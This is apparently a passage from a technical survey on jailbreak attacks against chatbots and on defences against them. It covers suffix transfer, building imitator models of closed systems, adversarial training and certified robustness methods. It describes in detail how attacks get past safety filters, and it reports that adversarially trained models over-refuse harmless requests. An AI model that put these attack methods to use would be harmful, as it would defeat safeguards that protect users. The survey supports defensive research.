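
The matching test with text used 16 vision-language models from Prismatic, a research collection. Each joins a vision encoder to an existing language model through a projector, a small network that converts image features into vectors the language model can take as input. Earlier attempts to transfer image jailbreaks between models in this collection had failed. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to optimise a text suffix on two models at a time, with 25 harmful requests, and tested it on the other 14 without showing them any image.

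A single suffix's success rate could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. All eight attacked pairs gave suffixes that worked on at least some other models. Success rates tended to be higher on models that shared the attacked pair's underlying language model, while the choice of vision encoder made little difference.

That pattern weakens the comparison a little. Without an image, two models built on the same language model are very similar, so part of the success is transfer within a model family. The best evidence for Gupta and colleagues' claim is the transfer between families, which was less consistent. Still, text transferred far better than images had on the same collection.

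These results suggest that restricting an attack to text makes it harder to find but also more portable. A soft prompt takes only a few gradient steps to find, but it consists of vectors in one model's embedding space. Finding a text suffix may take hundreds of thousands of trial runs, but any chatbot can take it as input, and chatbots are trained on much the same data. They share written language more than a token vocabulary. Zou and colleagues found that GCG suffixes transferred even between models whose tokenisers split the same suffix differently.

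The rounded prompts of Wu and colleagues show the trade in miniature. Rounding cut the accuracy of BERT-base's prompts from 50.6% to 12.9%, but the rounded prompts then scored between 10.8% and 12.0% on the five other models. Most of the value was lost in the conversion to text, and nearly all of what remained was portable. (Prompts from the larger models travelled less well.)

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, suggest how the same text can act on models with different coordinates. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models and measured each model's refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. For three of the four models, the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on new requests was how far it pushed the activations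 in the opposite direction. The size of this push also predicted which suffixes made for Llama 3.2 1B would work on Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding the push to GCG's objective raised the success rate across requests on Llama 3.2, but only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

Each model has its own refusal direction, so a vector chosen to lie along one model's direction probably won't line up with another's. A suffix doesn't have to be matched to a particular direction, because each model that processes it computes the resulting shift in its own coordinates.

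### Vectors that do transfer

The theory predicts that soft prompts should transfer between models whose coordinates already match. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, often with no loss of success.

The models' activations were compared using cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA). Cosine similarity measures how closely the two models' vectors for the same text point in the same direction. CKA measures how closely the similarities between texts in one model match those in the other, and rotating one model's coordinates doesn't change it.

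| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Developed independently | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some independent models scored almost as high on CKA as the fine-tuned copies, but their cosine similarity was close to zero. One would expect this if they had learned similar structures in differently rotated coordinates, as in the simple network.

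The exception matters in practice because companies often fine-tune open models for their own products. If such a company lets users submit embeddings, an attacker can probably use the original public model to find vectors that work on the company's version.

Another exception is an attack by Gupta and colleagues, who optimised noise on the vectors that come out of a vision-language model's projector. The attack transferred to other models, even though they found that no two models had similar representations of images at that point. The attacker in this experiment bypasses the projector and feeds the vectors directly to the language model, so differences between the projectors do not matter as long as the language models respond to the vectors in similar ways.

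An attacker can also try to undo the rotation. Wu and colleagues describe each soft vector by its cosine similarity to the embeddings of 8,192 tokens that both models share, and then search for a vector in the other model with the same similarities. In the idealised case this works perfectly, because rotating two vectors together leaves the angle between them unchanged:

cos(Qv, Qa) = cos(v, a)

The method recovered a good part of the accuracy lost when prompts were moved between real models. For prompts moved from RoBERTa-base to BERT-base, it raised accuracy from 0.12% to 31.3%, slightly better than hand-written prompts. Prompts moved from RoBERTa-large still reached at most 12.5%. The method needs the target model's embedding table but not its gradients, so it would save some computation for an attacker who has the weights, but it can't be used against a completely closed model.

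Gupta and colleagues suggest that a defender might use the rotation deliberately, by randomly permuting a model's weights. If an operator shuffled a public model's internal coordinates consistently, the model would behave the same on text, but vectors found on the public copy would not work on the shuffled one. However, legitimate users who send embeddings would need the shuffled embedding table, and anyone who compared it with the public one could work out the permutation.

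### Text that fails to transfer

An attack in data space doesn't always transfer. Meade and colleagues, whose GCG suffixes transferred inconsistently, also optimised three suffixes on two sizes of Llama 2 together, and two of the three produced no harmful answer from either model. Some attacks therefore fail to transfer because the search didn't find a suffix that worked on the original model.

Other failures seem to occur because the search optimizes too well against one model. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) calls a prompt data-specific if a harmful reply would be likely to follow it in the kind of text models learn from, and model-specific if it relies on one model's peculiarities. Most GCG suffixes are model-specific. They consist of real tokens that anyone can type, but they behave much like representation-space attacks.

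*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a related effect within a single model, Mistral 7B. Suffixes that GCG optimised poorly, with a final loss of at least 1.5, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, more often than well-optimised ones. Even ten steps of GCG gave suffixes that worked on 30% of other requests. This is probably because long optimisation fits the suffix to the details of one request, much as it fits a suffix to the details of one model.

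If that is right, fluent attacks should transfer better than gibberish, and mostly they do. LARGO's suffixes beat GCG's in eight of nine transfers between models. From Phi-3 to Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, they succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GCG's. Even so, LARGO's highest transfer success rate was 31.4%, between two sizes of Llama 2. *ASETF* (2024), which also translates optimised vectors into text, transferred better than other suffix attacks but was much less successful than on the models it was optimised for.

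Transfer also depends on which model the attack was built against. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested conversations that lead a model step by step towards a harmful answer. Conversations developed against a 70-billion-parameter model worked on an 8-billion-parameter model 92% of the time within four attempts, while transfer to the largest model was much weaker. Ball and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry with GCG, whose suffixes transferred more easily from the better-defended Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama. An attack that overcomes a strong defence can probably overcome a weak one, but one built against a weak defence may not be strong enough to transfer the other way.

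Similarity between models also affects how well text jailbreaks transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. The more alike two models' representations were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but no very similar pair showed weak transfer.

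The two findings are compatible, although this one seems to challenge the division between data space and representation space. Angell and colleagues measured similarity by checking which harmless prompts each model places close together, and this measure, like CKA, is unaffected by rotation. Text attacks seem to transfer only between models that organise their inputs in similar ways. Soft prompts also need the models' coordinates to match, which is a much stricter condition.

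An attacker can create some of this similarity. Angell and colleagues fine-tuned an imitator model using only a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. For a Qwen model trained on Gemma 2's answers, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Existing jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the target, and so did new GCG suffixes built on the imitator. Fine-tuning also made the imitator behave more like the target, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similar representations from that of similar behaviour. Either way, someone who can only send ordinary questions to a closed model can build a better stand-in for it and run the compute-heavy token search there.

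*AnchorRep* tries to defend against transfer by training a model to be less similar to others, as measured by CKA. Shuffling coordinates would not help, because it changes neither the CKA score nor the model's response to any text. To stop a text attack from transferring, the defender has to change what the model computes.

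## Training on continuous attacks to resist text attacks

Adversarial training is the standard defence against small pixel changes. For language models, searching for text attacks with methods such as GCG takes too much computation to do during training, so researchers have trained models on embedding-space attacks instead and then tested them on text attacks. This training protects models well against optimised suffixes but much less against reworded requests, and it makes many models refuse harmless questions.

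### A search inside every training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as two nested optimisations:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights and T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to input x. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed inputs it finds. The attack must be rerun at every training step because each update changes the model. For images, about ten steps of PGD are enough, which makes training take roughly ten times as long.

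For text, T(x) might contain the request followed by any 20 tokens, and a full GCG attack on one request takes 256,000 trial runs. R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) was the first method to make language models more robust by training on GCG attacks. It runs only five rounds of GCG on each harmful example. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports the computation this takes. Five rounds need 2,570 passes through the model (5 × 513 forward and 5 backward). With 32 harmful examples per step and 2,000 steps, the whole training needs about 166 million passes. With GCG's usual 500 rounds, it would need more than 16 billion.

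### Ten small steps in embedding space

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with an attack on the request's own embeddings. Each embedding eᵢ may move by a vector δᵢ of limited length:

e₁ + δ₁, …, eₙ + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

They set ε relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings, at 5% for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and 7.5% for Zephyr 7B. The attack takes ten signed gradient steps towards a harmful reply ŷ. The model then takes a training step on three losses added together:

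−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y_u | x_u)

The first term raises the probability of a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The second lowers the probability of the harmful reply. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, because otherwise it could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. The second term can fall without limit, so the method gives almost no reward for lowering it below a cutoff.

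This method is called continuous adversarial training, or CAT. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version f₀ by measuring how much the refusal has gained on the harmful reply:

h = log[ f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ] − log[ f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

It then minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25 the target is h = 2, so the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of a refusal by e², or about 7.4, and it rises if the odds increase further.

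Each embedding attack takes 20 passes. By this count, R2D2 needs 299 times as much computation as CAPO and about 700 times as much as CAT. The difference in practice is probably smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 128 GPU-hours for R2D2, a figure taken from R2D2's developers, and about 13 for CAT on a model of the same size, which is still a tenfold difference.

The table shows attack success on 40 harmful requests before and after CAT. AutoDAN evolves whole jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, while PAIR rewords the request. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

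| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

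GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model, although none had been trained on GCG suffixes. The embedding attacks caused the drop. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the same data without attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Adding even a one-step attack to the training lowered it by 62.5 points.

CAPO did even better on Phi-3 Mini, where GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR failed on every request. The paper describes this as 100% robustness, but prompts that began with 64 examples of a model complying still succeeded 17.5% of the time.

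An embedding attack with no limit on the perturbation size ε still broke every trained model. Xhonneux and colleagues take this as a sign that the training hadn't merely masked the gradients. It also means that the models can still produce harmful replies, and that training has only increased the perturbation needed to elicit them.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, which would make the embedding attack a quick substitute for GCG in testing. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models, all variants of Gemma 2B.

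### Refusing to tell a story

R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, which had the same grammar as the harmful requests in its training data. It seems to have learned to refuse requests because of their grammar. For example, it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions.

CAT did much better on this test, except with Phi-3 Mini. The gap was narrower when Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 exam questions in chat format. R2D2 refused 308, Zephyr with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none. Exam benchmarks normally leave out the chat format, so they don't measure these refusals.

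Besides increasing refusals, CAT can worsen a model's answers to ordinary questions. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with CAT and had another language model compare their answers to ordinary questions with those of an older reference model. Mistral 7B's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, Llama 3.1 8B's from 86% to 46%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's only from 91% to 77%. A model with a win rate as low as Mistral's is hardly usable, however well it resists GCG.

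### One real prompt in the ball

CAT's weakness against PAIR makes sense given the distances between token embeddings. Two perpendicular embeddings of equal length are 1.41 times that length apart, which is 28 times a radius of 5% of the length. For a second token to lie within that radius, its embedding would need a cosine similarity of at least 0.99875 with the first. So the ball of that radius around a request almost always contains no real prompt except the request itself, and a reworded request is far outside it.

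By contrast, an image attacker limited to changes of at most 8 brightness levels can submit any of up to 17³⁰⁷² storable versions of a CIFAR-10 image.

MixAT, the method of Dékány and colleagues, moves the ball to places where attackers actually go. It paraphrases a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then runs the embedding attack around the paraphrase:

allowed inputs = { x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

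By default, half the training batches use paraphrases and the rest use the plain requests.

Dékány and colleagues tested models with plain requests and six kinds of attack, and counted a request as broken if any of the seven worked. This worst-case rate is sensible because a real attacker can try several methods. They also counted how many of 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, each model answered.

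| Model | Worst-case attack success: undefended | CAT | MixAT | XSTest answered: undefended | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15% | 98.8% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 25% | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15% | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

On Qwen 14B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 70% to 5%, but reduced PAIR's only from 82.5% to 72.5%. MixAT reduced PAIR's success rate to 7.5%, even though its training used a different kind of rewording. Training on the paraphrases alone left worst-case attack success rates of 70% to 100%. MixAT also needs new attacks generated throughout training. When Dékány and colleagues computed all the attacks in advance on the model before adversarial training, the worst-case rate on Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5%.

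Three of the four models trained with MixAT refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest, so part of their robustness may come from a general tendency to refuse.

These tests also used only 40 harmful requests, and results can vary a lot between papers. Two papers that appear to have tested the same two released models disagree about which one resists PAIR better. Xhonneux and colleagues measured PAIR's success at 60% on R2D2 (though they give 40% elsewhere in their paper) and 10% on CAT, while Dékány and colleagues measured 7.5% on R2D2 and 42.5% on CAT.

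Latent adversarial training, or LAT, perturbs the model's hidden activations instead of its input embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) splits the network into a first part f and a second part g, and trains g(f(x) + δ) to give the right reply for the worst small δ. A deeper layer may represent a request's meaning more directly than its wording, so perturbing it could cover more paraphrases. The released Llama 3 model had a worst-case rate of 40% in the tests by Dékány and colleagues and answered 63.6% of XSTest, arguably a better compromise than MixAT's. But Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce the model with the public code, and their own version had a worst-case rate of 67.5%.

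### Why it works against suffixes at all

Distance explains why CAT fails against paraphrases, but it makes CAT's success against GCG harder to understand. A GCG suffix adds 20 new tokens, so the resulting prompt is also outside the ball of embedding changes that CAT trains on. One guess is that suffixes and embedding changes have similar effects deeper in the network. Ball and colleagues found that successful suffixes push activations away from the refusal direction, and small embedding changes may do the same. A paraphrase might instead make a harmful request look like an innocent one.

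Fu and Wang give the first theoretical account. They study a simple linear transformer that reads N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. A matrix W turns each example into an embedding. Training perturbs the embeddings by up to ε, while the attacker at test time perturbs the last M examples by up to ρ before W is applied. The error under attack is at most

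O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches different directions. A larger ε makes the bound smaller. The intuition is that W turns an input change of length ρ into an embedding change of length at most σ_max · ρ, so a large enough embedding ball covers everything the attacker can do.

This may not explain much about text. The attacker in the theorem can change inputs by arbitrarily small amounts, so the theorem doesn't account for tokens being discrete. In a real model, changing one token moves its embedding much further than the ε used in training. A falling upper bound also doesn't guarantee that the error falls.

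The theory suggests that W should have neither very large nor very small singular values, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT. With the penalty, Mistral's win rate rose from 16% to 29% at similar levels of robustness, but Llama 3.1's fell from 46% to 30%. Fu and Wang also cut the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could account for the improvement on Mistral.

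### Better examples or better perturbations?

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* divides the errors of adversarial training into two kinds. The training may miss the worst perturbation near a request, or it may have no examples near the prompts people will use. CAT addresses only the first, so a trained model may still answer a harmful request that is phrased in the past tense or in another language. The paper proposes using a diffusion language model to generate 1,000 prompts that could plausibly lead to each harmful reply, then running CAT around the 16 most effective. Like MixAT, this method changes the prompts around which training searches for perturbations. The paper reports substantially better robustness than earlier methods.

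Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the same examples but give more weight to those the model handles worst, in proportion to exp(loss/τ). If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at τ = 1 and 55% at τ = 10. On Mistral 7B, this weighting cut average attack success from 44% with CAPO to 21%. On Llama 3 8B, one version stopped every attack but answered only 65% of harmless requests. The tests included GCG, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks but not PAIR or persuasive paraphrases, the attacks that CAT handles worst.

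Training directly on text attacks has meanwhile become more practical, because language models can write strong attacks in far fewer attempts than GCG. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, did this for prompt injection, using a PAIR-style search that tries 240 injections for each training example and keeps the strongest. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with an evolutionary search that could make up to 800 attempts:

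| Training | Success of the evolutionary search |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Text attacks, usual loss | 29.2% |
| Text attacks, new loss | 12.3% |

The usual loss keeps the trained model close to the undefended model on attacked inputs, where the undefended model behaves badly. The new loss instead compares the trained model's behaviour on an attacked input with the undefended model's behaviour on the same input without the injection.

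Chen and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on injections they had already found by attacking Llama, so they did not need to run a new search. Embedding perturbations would have to be recomputed for each model. Reusing text attacks therefore offsets some of the extra computation they require.

Chen and colleagues also tried continuous training, inserting ten free vectors into each injection. Attack success ranged from 2.2% to 7.0% across six configurations, compared with 1.8% for training on simple fixed text templates. One configuration cut the score on a difficult exam benchmark from 46.5% to 25.9%. The comparison used only fixed test attacks, and continuous training might have compared better under an adaptive search. An earlier template-trained defence on Qwen allowed 2.2% of fixed attacks but 78.8% of adaptive ones.

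### Robust accuracy in vision

Image researchers can train on the same set of changes that they use for testing. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of white-box and black-box attacks. These are its figures for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, as of April 2026:

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
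|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best entry is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. Another entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack using BPDA, the technique that broke thermometer encoding. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) notes that all 98 robust models in this category date from 2018 to 2024, so the record is at least two years old. He also found that these models are on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

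The 73.71% and MixAT's worst-case rate of 15% on Zephyr do not show that the chatbot is more robust, because the two attackers work under different limits and have different goals. AutoAttack is also probably much closer to the strongest possible attack on its models than any set of text attacks is to the strongest possible attack on a chatbot. Accuracy under attack penalises a useless classifier, since one that gives every image the same label scores only 10% on CIFAR-10. But a chatbot can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a jailbreak rate means little without a measure of how often the model answers harmless requests.

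In both vision and language, adversarial training greatly reduces the success of attacks similar to those used in training, but it usually makes models less useful. Image researchers already train on the right set of attacks, yet their best model still gets about a quarter of images wrong under attack. This suggests that a chatbot trained on exactly the kinds of prompt that attackers use might still fail often.

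## What a finite set of inputs lets a defender prove

Training against known attacks can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried, but a proof can. Discreteness seems to help the defender here. An attacker who swaps words has a finite list of options, so the defender can in principle run the model on every one. If the model passes them all, the defender has a proof, called a certificate, that the list contains no adversarial example.

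If each word in a five-word sentence can stay or be replaced by one of eight permitted synonyms, the sentence has 9⁵ = 59,049 versions. A small classifier that handles 1,000 texts a second can check them all in about a minute. Exhaustive checking takes far longer when the attacker can choose any tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, checking every two-token suffix at that speed takes a month, and checking every three-token suffix takes about 4,000 years. GCG usually uses 20 tokens, which allow around 10⁹⁴ suffixes.

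In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier that reads short film-review sentences character by character. They checked every variant an attacker could make with up to three typos, each replacing a character with one beside it on the keyboard. One short sentence had 2,951 variants, and the sentence with the most had 1,436,026. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after three kinds of training.

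| Training | No typos | HotFlip attack | Every variant checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

When researchers checked every typo variant, accuracy after adversarial training fell from 74.9% to 25.8%. The training had looked successful because HotFlip missed most of the harmful typos. ARCA and GBDA later also missed known solutions on GPT-2.

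### Interval bounds for word substitutions

The last row of the table comes from interval bound propagation, a method from image research that covers all the variants in two passes through the network. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied it to synonyms in three steps:

1. For each word, take the embeddings of the word and its permitted synonyms, and record the smallest and largest value of every coordinate. These ranges form a box.
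2. Carry the ranges through the network, working out at each operation the lowest and highest result they allow.
3. Compare the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label beats the highest possible score for any other, no combination of synonyms can change the label.

The method's guarantees are sound, but it can fail to certify inputs that are robust. Suppose a word and its only synonym have embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 1), and a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂. The unit gives 2 for the word and 1 for the synonym. But the box allows any x₁ from 1 to 2 and any x₂ from 0 to 1, so the computed range runs from −1 to 4. If a positive result means the correct label, the method can't certify this pair, although both words give positive results. It fails because the box includes corners that match no word, such as (1, 1), where the unit gives −1.

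Interval bounds are therefore a continuous relaxation of the finite set of inputs, so the defender has to prove robustness even to inputs that match no real word. This loses part of the advantage of a finite vocabulary.

Training can make up for much of the pessimism by minimising the worst-case loss that the bounds allow. Jia and colleagues did this for film reviews, which had a median of 10³¹ variants each. They could certify 0.1% of reviews for an ordinary network and 74.2% for one trained with the bounds. The trained network's accuracy was 75.0% against a genetic search for bad substitutions, so its worst-case accuracy is between 74.2% and 75.0%. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic search took over three hours.

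A simpler defence would give synonyms the same embedding, so that swapping them doesn't change the model's output. Jia and colleagues found that chains of synonyms would then merge 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Rounding colours to a few levels had the same problem on CIFAR-10.

These certificates guarantee only that one classifier's label won't change under a fixed list of swaps. They don't cover inserted words or rewritten sentences, and they have not scaled to large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval bound even for BERT, because the intervals widen exponentially with depth.

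Recent work has made more progress on length than on depth. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) study small state-space models, which summarise everything read so far in a state of fixed size. In the simplest case, each new token updates the state by h ← a·h + u, with a between 0 and 1, so uncertainty from earlier tokens shrinks with each update. If a is 0.9 and each token adds 0.01 of uncertainty, the total never exceeds 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the text. Their certificates cover any number of copies of a passage, with different changes in each copy. On one task, small minGRU models kept most of their certificates and over 80% ordinary accuracy, while the better-known Mamba design fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

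In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid the depth problem by analysing only the last layer of a guardrail classifier, a filter that screens text for a chatbot. They drew boxes around the activations that toxic texts produce and computed the lowest harm score inside each box. All three classifiers failed, because each would label some points in the boxes harmless. Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes but can't convert them back into prompts. A hole may be an empty corner of the box, like (1, 1) in the example.

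### Erasing the attacker's tokens

No interval bound will cover 10⁹⁴ suffixes on a large chatbot. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, found a way to avoid examining the suffixes at all. Their method, erase-and-check, puts a filter in front of the chatbot and runs it several times:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, repeating until d tokens are gone.
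3. Block the prompt if the filter calls any of these versions harmful.

If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a request, one of the erased versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, erase-and-check is guaranteed to block it with any such suffix. For d = 20, 21 runs of the filter cover all 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes. Discreteness helps the defender most here, because there are only a few places where the insertion might start, and trying each one is certain to undo it. This method can't undo a small change to every pixel of an image.

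The guaranteed detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for this task. Without erase-and-check, a GCG attack using 12 tokens cut the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero. With d = 20, both versions of erase-and-check still accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts.

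The computation required depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. If a 40-token prompt may contain one block of up to 20 inserted tokens anywhere, there are 610 versions to check. If those tokens may be scattered, there are about 600 billion. Even with DistilBERT and harmless prompts averaging 14 tokens, checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

The certificate covers the filter's verdict, not the chatbot's reply, and only for requests that the filter already recognises. A reworded request counts as a new one. The test requests were blunt and came from a public benchmark, and DistilBERT had trained on 400 others from the same set. Its 100% score is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a persuasive story or a disguised question.

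Raising d also makes false alarms more likely. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" looks more harmful when it is cut off after "kill". Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on truncated harmless prompts and telling Llama 2 to treat incomplete requests as harmless.

### A stronger attack on existing defences

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a stronger attack to show how weak existing defences are, then calculated how much robustness they could prove.

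The attack, I²-GCG, is mostly a careful version of GCG. It measures the loss on the complete defended system instead of the chatbot alone, and it ensures that the tokens it searches over are exactly those the model will receive. It starts each search from the previous search's suffix. Instead of using the gradient, it chooses replacement tokens at random and tests them. The table shows success against Llama 3 8B behind a perplexity filter.

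| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 steps | 99.3% |
| 100 steps | 88.0% |
| 100 steps, ignoring the filter during the search | 8.0% |
| 100 steps, without matching the tokens | 9.3% |
| 100 steps, same starting suffix every time | 36.0% |
| 100 steps, shortlisting tokens by gradient | 42.7% |

Either of the two worst mistakes would have led a tester to conclude that the defence was over 90% robust. The gradient did harm here, but its effect varied widely, with success rates of 42%, 82% and 4% in three runs.

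Chen and colleagues tested the perplexity filter and three defences that add protective text to the prompt, each on three chatbots. When the attacker built suffixes without access to the defence, refusal rates were 90% to 100% in many of the 12 combinations. When the attacker had access, refusal rates fell to 0% in 11 combinations and to 2% in the other. Any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a successful attack.

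Defences that randomly alter the prompt still refused 62% to 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't trust these figures, because randomness can have the same effect as gradient masking. They note that adding "do not answer this question" to a request for bomb-making instructions made one randomised detector classify it as safe. This example is weak, since a chatbot that followed the added instruction would do no harm, but their general concern is reasonable and led them to proofs.

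### Certificates from random copies

Randomised smoothing replaces a model's single answer with its average answer over many noisy copies of the input. For images, the noise is usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the correct label on a share p of the noisy copies, then after any change of Euclidean length r it still does so on at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The majority label is safe as long as this stays above one half, so the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is about 1.16.

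Gaussian noise can't be meaningfully added to tokens, so text defences mask or replace tokens at random. Chen and colleagues smooth a safety detector, a chatbot told to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". One version masks each token with probability β, has another model fill the gaps, and passes the result to the detector.

The proof finds the worst case by treating every possible noisy text as an item in a knapsack problem. An item's weight is its probability under the original prompt, and its value is its probability under the attacked one. The detector flags items with a total weight of p. The proof assumes that these items have the smallest possible total value, so it takes items in increasing order of value divided by weight until their total weight reaches p.

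Suppose β = 0.1 and the attacker replaces two tokens. In 1% of copies the noise masks both positions, and these copies look the same for either prompt. The other 99% reveal at least one original token, so they can't come from the attacked prompt and have no value. If the detector flags 99.9% of copies of the original, at most 99 points of that can be worthless, and the remaining 0.9 must come from the shared copies. The detector therefore flags at least 0.9% of the attacked copies. For d replaced tokens, the bound is

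p − (1 − βᵈ)

or zero if that is negative. With three replaced tokens, the same detector has no guarantee left. No better method can improve the bound without knowing more about the detector than p.

A majority vote is hopeless with numbers this small. Chen and colleagues instead block a prompt if the detector's average exceeds 0.000046, or about one flagged copy in 22,000. These are the average numbers of replaced tokens they could certify on 50 harmful requests:

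| Detector | Random masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Short requests leave little room to certify more than two tokens. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an attacker could replace an average of 2.12 tokens before the harm might disappear. Certifying more than that would force the detector to block harmless text. One version did certify 2.76 tokens, apparently because GPT-4o put harmful words back when it filled the gaps in the prompt.

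They also report an average of 6.41 tokens for suffix attacks with random replacement. In that test they added 20 copies of a padding string and smoothed everything except the first ten tokens. The figure counts replacements within the smoothed region. The certificate doesn't cover insertions or deletions, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to six arbitrary appended tokens. A 20-token GCG suffix is well outside what the certificate covers.

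The certificates take a lot of computation. Each one used a million noisy copies of one request, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. A live filter would also need tens of thousands of copies of every prompt to detect a flag rate of one in 22,000. The low threshold is another weakness. Chen and colleagues set it using harmless prompts whose noisy copies never triggered the detector, but they give no false-alarm rate for other prompts. Raising the threshold to 10% cuts the average certified radius to zero.

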